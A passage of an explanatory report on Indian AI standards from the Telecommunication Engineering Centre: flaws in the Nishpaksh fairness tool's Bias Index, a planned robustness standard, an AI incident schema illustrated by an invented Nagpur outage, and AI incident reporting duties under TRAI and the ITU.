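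The equalized-odds figures are also wrong under the paper's definitions. It defines equalized odds as the sum of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates, and average odds difference as half the sum of the same gaps with their signs kept. Equalized odds must be at least twice the size of the average odds difference, but in the table they are the same size. The baseline's equalized-odds value should be 0.352, not 0.176.

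A more serious problem is how the Bias Index is defined. The 2022 formula measures distance from ideal values. The 2026 formula from Prakash and colleagues instead measures distance from the baseline model, so the baseline gets a perfect index of 0 however unequal its results are. This reverses the ranking of the two models. With the figures in the table, the 2022 formula gives 0.38 for the baseline and 0.18 for the race-biased model, while the 2026 formula gives 0 and 0.20.

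They also inverted the disparate impact ratio, putting the privileged group in the numerator. A ratio can rise much further above 1 than it can fall below it, so this can raise the index even when the data and the model stay the same. For gender in the original census data, the ratio would change from 0.36 to 2.78, and the 2022 Bias Index would rise from 0.31 to 0.81.

The paper gives no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the three models, so it is unclear which formula the software uses. IIIT Delhi has made the source code public, so an auditor could check. These may be only mistakes in writing up the test, but the tool's main claimed benefit is reproducible audits. No independent test appears to have been published, and one would help because Agarwal co-wrote the scoring method, ran the consultation on the standard and co-wrote the paper on the tool.

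### Beyond tables, and into use

Like the standard, Nishpaksh covers only supervised models on tabular data. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, proposes extending the standard to images, text and large language models.

For images, they suggested recording visual attributes such as apparent age and gender in tables, so that assessors could use ordinary statistical tests. They also suggested testing a model on datasets other than its own and using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. For text, an assessor could swap "he" and "she" in the test data and check whether the model performs equally well. Another test measures whether a model associates words like "engineer" more closely with men than with women.

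An assessor could test a language model by comparing how likely it is to produce each of two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, or by checking whether its writing describes some groups more negatively than others. The paper cites research in which ChatGPT associated leadership more strongly with men when it wrote letters of recommendation.

These are established research methods, but the proposal is closer to a list of tests than a draft standard. It doesn't set thresholds or explain how to combine the results into a Bias Index. Combining them would be difficult because the current formula compares rates of favourable outcomes between groups, and a letter of recommendation has no single outcome to count.

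TEC is also working with Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham (Amrita University) on TRACK-LLM, a separate project on language models. IndiaAI selected the project in October 2024, and in August 2026 the university described it as still in development. It is meant to test more than fairness, including qualities such as transparency, traceability and contextual understanding.

TEC does not appear to have revised the fairness standard since 2023. Prakash and colleagues still cited the original edition when they wrote about Nishpaksh in January 2026, and said that practical tools for applying it were "largely absent". Nishpaksh has so far made little difference. By late 2026, AIKosh, the government's online AI repository, had recorded 1,100 views of the tool but only four downloads, though some users may have taken the code from GitHub instead. There is no public record of any AI system receiving a rating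 or certificate under the standard, but a company could assess itself without telling anyone.

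## After fairness: robustness, AI incidents and the limits of TEC's remit

After publishing the fairness standard, TEC started work on two more AI standards. One would rate how well an AI system withstands faults and attacks, and the other sets out how to record AI failures. Both concern telecom networks and what TEC calls digital infrastructure, so they are closer to its usual work than the fairness standard, which can apply to bank loans.

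### Robustness

A robust AI system keeps working acceptably when its inputs are unusual, someone attacks it or part of it breaks. In late 2024 TEC proposed a voluntary standard for assessing and rating robustness and asked for comments by 15 December, according to the trade-press report *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*.

There is little public information about what TEC planned to measure. Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time* mentions the time a company takes to restore a system after an outage, and the possibility that companies would certify themselves, but it is weak evidence because it is only a brief summary of a press report. Recovery time would be an awkward measure of an AI system because it depends heavily on the operator's staff and spare equipment.

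AIShield, a Bosch startup that sells AI security tools, has given a fuller idea of what such a standard could contain. *AIShield Information for NIST* (Govindarajulu and Dash, 2024) answers questions from the US standards agency on the company's behalf. Part of it covers robustness in "telecom networks and other digital infrastructure", which is close to TEC's own wording, and it lists DoT among the bodies whose working groups AIShield has helped. Govindarajulu and Dash may have reused material prepared for TEC, but this is a guess.

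They proposed testing a system before deployment to find its limits, then monitoring it in use. For a spam filter on a phone network, a tester would first measure accuracy on ordinary messages, then reword spam to evade the filter and count how many messages get through. Other measures include response time, the share of training data an attacker could corrupt, and drift (gradual change in the incoming data or the model's results).

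Combining these measures into one rating would be harder than it was for fairness. Each fairness metric has an ideal value, so TEC's method can average how far the metrics fall from their ideals. There is no obvious way to average a delay in milliseconds with a percentage of successful attacks. The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Govindarajulu and Dash wanted testers to assume the most skilled attacker possible, but a system that passes this year could fail against an attack invented next year.

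Agarwal and Nene wrote in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (September 2025) that TEC was still developing the robustness standard "along similar lines" to the fairness one. No published version had been found by early December 2026, almost two years after the deadline for comments, which is longer than the whole fairness project took.

### A format for AI incidents

The incident standard progressed faster. Like the fairness standard, it began as a research paper by Avinash Agarwal, this time with Manisha Nene of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

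In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (January 2025), Agarwal and Nene compared the two main public collections of AI failures. As of September 2024, the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents and the AIAAIC Repository held 1,009. Researchers could not easily combine them because the AI Incident Database had no field for the name or purpose of the AI application, and the AIAAIC Repository had none for the people affected. The AIAAIC Repository also included smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, which Agarwal and Nene did not count as an AI incident because no AI application had caused it.

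They proposed a schema (a fixed list of fields for every record) and a taxonomy (a set of categories for sorting incidents). The schema has 30 fields. Six of them are in neither existing database: the application's version, the severity and cause of the incident, and harm to property, mental health and human rights. Four fields, which hold the submitter's details and sources, are hidden from the public.

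The taxonomy sorts incidents in five ways:

- **Type**, such as network disruption, security breach or "AI mismanagement", which includes faulty AI decisions.
- **Affected system**, such as the core network, the access network that connects users, or cloud infrastructure.
- **Severity**, from low (brief slowdowns) through moderate (regional outages) and high (significant disruptions) to critical (major nationwide outages).
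- **Cause**: AI misconfiguration, an error in predictive maintenance, a security vulnerability or human error.
- **Harm**, under the same eight headings as the schema, from physical injury to human rights.

By June 2025, TEC was consulting on a draft standard for reporting AI incidents. According to Grover (2025), in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*, the draft asked companies to record events such as telecom outages, power grid failures and AI mismanagement. It favoured learning from incidents over penalising those who report them, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

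*India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) reported on 24 December that TEC had released the standard as TEC 57090:2025. According to Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom*, TEC's head presented the standard at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit as voluntary and the first of its kind in the world for telecom networks. The final text is probably close to the paper, though TEC may have changed individual fields.

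### One outage as a record

An invented case shows how a record would work under the paper's schema. Operator X uses AI software to switch off mobile base stations when demand is low. On a festival evening in Nagpur, a newly updated version forecasts low demand and shuts down 240 busy stations. Phones across the city lose service for three hours.

| Fields | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and title | 2026-014, "Energy-saving software shuts down Nagpur base stations" |
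| Summary | An account of the outage in up to 250 words |
| Date and location | 14 January 2026, 19:10; Nagpur, Maharashtra |
| Affected parties and sectors | Subscribers, and shops that take mobile payments; telecom and retail |
| Issue | Wrong automated decision |
| Application name, version and purpose | CellSaver 4.2; saves energy at idle base stations |
| Technology | Machine-learning forecast of demand |
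| Deployer and developer | Operator X; Vendor Y |
| Transparency | Engineers could see the shutdown commands but not the reason for them |
| Severity | Moderate |
| Cause | AI misconfiguration |
| Harm (eight fields) | Economic: lost sales. Reputational: complaints about Operator X. Psychological: distress among people who could not call relatives. None known in the other five |
| Link | A local news report |
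| Hidden fields | Submitter's name and email, news sources, extra information |

Such a record would help another operator running CellSaver 4.2, because it gives the version and the fault. But the example shows several weaknesses in the format.

The paper gives regional outages as an example of moderate severity, so losing all phone service in a large city gets the same grade as a partial loss of service quality. The schema has no field for how long an incident lasted or how many people it affected. An operator could put both in the summary, but a researcher could not easily sort or add up figures in free text. The schema also lacks separate fields for incident type and affected system, though the taxonomy has categories for both.

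Some of the categories overlap. The Nagpur outage is a network disruption, but it also fits AI mismanagement, because a faulty AI decision caused it. Its cause could be classed as misconfiguration, if someone set a threshold wrongly, or as human error, if Vendor Y designed the software without allowing for festivals. Nobody may know which on the first night, so someone would have to update the record later. None of the four causes clearly covers drift. Two careful operators could therefore file the same failure differently, even though a common format is supposed to prevent that.

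### Who has to report

The standard supplies a format for records. A rule that made reporting mandatory would also have to specify who files a record, for which incidents, with whom and by when.

The Gazette notification that lists the incident standard, dated 17 April 2026 and published a week later, does not create such a duty. TEC's notice describes both listed documents as standards "for telecommunication equipment", although the incident standard sets out a database format. The notice does not list the fairness standard, and no other notification of it has been found.

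In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene argue that India should create a reporting duty. The paper first appeared in September 2025 and later in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. They state that the views are personal.

A review of India's existing reporting rules found that all of them concern security or personal data. Two sets of telecom rules from 2024 require companies to report a security incident within six hours, but only if it poses a risk to cyber security. The rules of CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, mainly list events such as unauthorised access. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 covers breaches of personal data.

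The Nagpur outage involved no attacker or leak, so most of these rules would not apply. But Agarwal and Nene concede that CERT-In's definition of a "cyber incident" is broad enough to cover an AI failure that takes down an entire network. Operator X might therefore have to report the outage, and the legal gap is clearest for failures that don't cause one.

Their best example is beamforming, in which a 5G antenna directs its signal towards users. Suppose engineers train the AI model mostly on users along one diagonal path across an area, then test it on more data from the same path. The model appears to work perfectly, but people elsewhere in the area get worse service. Nobody has attacked the network and it has not gone down, so no rule requires a report.

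The example also shows the limits of a reporting duty, because an operator cannot report a fault that its tests have missed. Two of the paper's other proposals would help. Customers could file reports voluntarily, and operators would have to assess the risks of their AI systems regularly.

Another difficulty is deciding which failures matter enough to report. For infrastructure, the EU's AI Act counts only a "serious and irreversible disruption", which would exclude the Nagpur outage because service came back. Agarwal and Nene consider this threshold too high. Their definition of an AI incident includes "the introduction of bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", and their examples include voice recognition errors in customer service. A large operator could have thousands of those a day. Agarwal and Nene would make reporting compulsory only for high-risk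 failures, so the amount operators had to report would depend on how regulators define high risk.

They also recognise that companies fear for their reputation and may worry about liability. They would protect companies that report in good faith, remove identifying details from shared records, and penalise companies that fail to report. This is compatible with the draft standard's emphasis on learning, since companies would not be penalised for the incident itself.

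No general duty to report AI incidents was in force by early December 2026, but the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had proposed a reporting duty for telecom operators. Its draft guidelines of 30 October would require board-approved AI policies, risk classification, human oversight and reports of serious incidents, according to Baburajan's *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (2026). Operators would send the reports to TRAI and would be answerable for AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026).

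The draft would require operators to report incidents of critical and high severity, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). If TRAI used the severity scale from Agarwal and Nene's paper, the Nagpur outage would be only moderate and Operator X would not have to report it. TRAI would need either a different scale or a lower threshold to cover city-wide failures. It has not yet specified how quickly operators must report, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. Comments were originally due by 27 November, but TRAI has probably allowed more time, since it has attached an extension letter to the draft on its website.

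Who would run a database is also undecided. In June 2025 an unnamed official told Grover that the plan was to create a central repository. Agarwal and Nene suggest TEC or TRAI, while CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, has proposed a separate database authority. Agarwal and Nene argue against a government department, which might lack expertise and have conflicts of interest, and against a private body, which companies might not trust. They prefer a specialised technical organisation under some government oversight. TEC has the technical staff, but it is part of a government department, so their objection partly applies to it. There is no public sign that a repository is operating.

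### The proposal to the ITU

The official who spoke to Grover also said India would propose the standard to the ITU. DoT did so on 22 September 2025, before TEC had released the final version in India. DoT's *Proposal for a new work item* (2025) went to the October meeting of Study Group 21, whose work includes AI in cable networks.

The proposal is much narrower than TEC's standard. It covers AI incidents only in integrated broadband cable networks, which leaves out mobile networks and power grids. According to ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*, it would include failures such as badly personalised services, poor accessibility for some users and weaknesses in the systems that control access to paid channels. The scope is probably narrow because of the choice of study group. Agarwal, who had chaired India's working group on cable and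 television, is one of three editors.

The ITU registered the project in November 2025, with a target date of July 2026. In June 2026 DoT submitted *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) for a meeting that began on 6 July. There is no known record of approval. If the ITU approves the text, it will become a Recommendation, which is voluntary for countries and companies.

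TEC's fairness work has also reached the ITU through a different study group. Agarwal and Nene's governance paper reports that the group's draft Recommendation on conversational AI lists the Fairness Score and Bias Index among its metrics.

### How Indian bodies divide the work

TEC is one of several public bodies in India that work on AI standards, and no AI law divides the work between them.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has the widest role and provides much of the money. It funds Nishpaksh through its IndiaAI programme. IndiaAI has also invited proposals for tools that stress-test AI systems under adverse conditions, which overlaps with TEC's robustness project. The IndiaAI Safety Institute also works on risk management and ethical frameworks.

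In July 2023, the month TEC published its fairness standard, the telecom regulator TRAI recommended regulating AI according to risk. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* describes this approach as self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. The October 2026 draft would apply it to operators in much more detail.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) represents India in international work on AI standards and adopts international documents for use in India. Its *Overview of LITD 30* describes how its AI committee follows the joint AI committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, whose member countries comment on drafts. In late 2025 BIS (2025) invited comments on a document about measuring and treating bias throughout an AI system's life. TEC's fairness standard covers the same subject, so an Indian developer may have to choose between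 two official approaches to bias.

Agarwal and Nene's governance paper divides such work into five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. For fairness in India, they place TEC's standard under both standards and assessment procedures, and Nishpaksh and the Fairness Score under tools and metrics. In the laws layer, India has a national AI strategy in place of a law. Certification is still developing, with some discussion of voluntary assessment laboratories at universities. For AI incidents, they found gaps in all five layers, although TEC has since filled part of the gap in standards.

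The framework is useful for finding what is missing, but it doesn't show which body should fill the gap, because it assigns standards and assessment procedures to "standards organizations", which could mean either TEC or the Bureau of Indian Standards.

### Should a telecom body write standards for other sectors?

The best argument for TEC is practical. It has long experience writing specifications and certifying products, and India had no AI fairness rating when TEC began work on one. DoT can also take TEC's work to the ITU.

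The official quoted by Grover argued that other sectors could use the incident format too, because they all use AI. This is convincing for most of the format's fields, since a date, a software version or a cause means much the same to a power company as to a phone company. Failures also spread between sectors. Base stations need electricity, for example, and a shared format would make it easier to trace an outage to a fault in the grid.

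But TEC has little authority outside telecom. Section 19 covers only telecommunication, so a power company can ignore the incident standard and a bank can ignore the fairness standard. A telecom body also could not make power companies contribute to a central repository without help from another ministry or regulator.

TEC also lacks the knowledge of each sector that a fairness assessment needs. Agarwal and Nene themselves reject a single regulator for all AI, because assessment procedures and certification requirements would differ greatly between healthcare and telecom. NASSCOM had made a similar point about the fairness draft. TEC's method lets assessors set thresholds for each use, but someone who understands hospitals still has to decide what gap between groups of patients is acceptable. The incident format is easier to share across sectors because recording a failure doesn't require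 deciding how much harm is tolerable.

Another drawback is that TEC's format duplicates international work. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for use in any sector, and NIST describes an international project, ISO/IEC 25870, that aims to remain compatible with it. A vendor that sells AI in several countries would have reason to prefer one of these to an Indian format. TEC's format would add most where it covers details specific to networks, such as whether the fault was in the core or at a base station.

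TEC's legal route is clearest for AI built into telecom equipment. Agarwal and Nene propose adding checks for fairness, robustness and security to MTCTE, the mandatory certification scheme for that equipment. A vendor would then have to pass an AI test before selling software built into a base station. This would be a large change because DoT currently excludes quality and reliability from what a certificate covers. TEC would also first need a robustness standard to test against.
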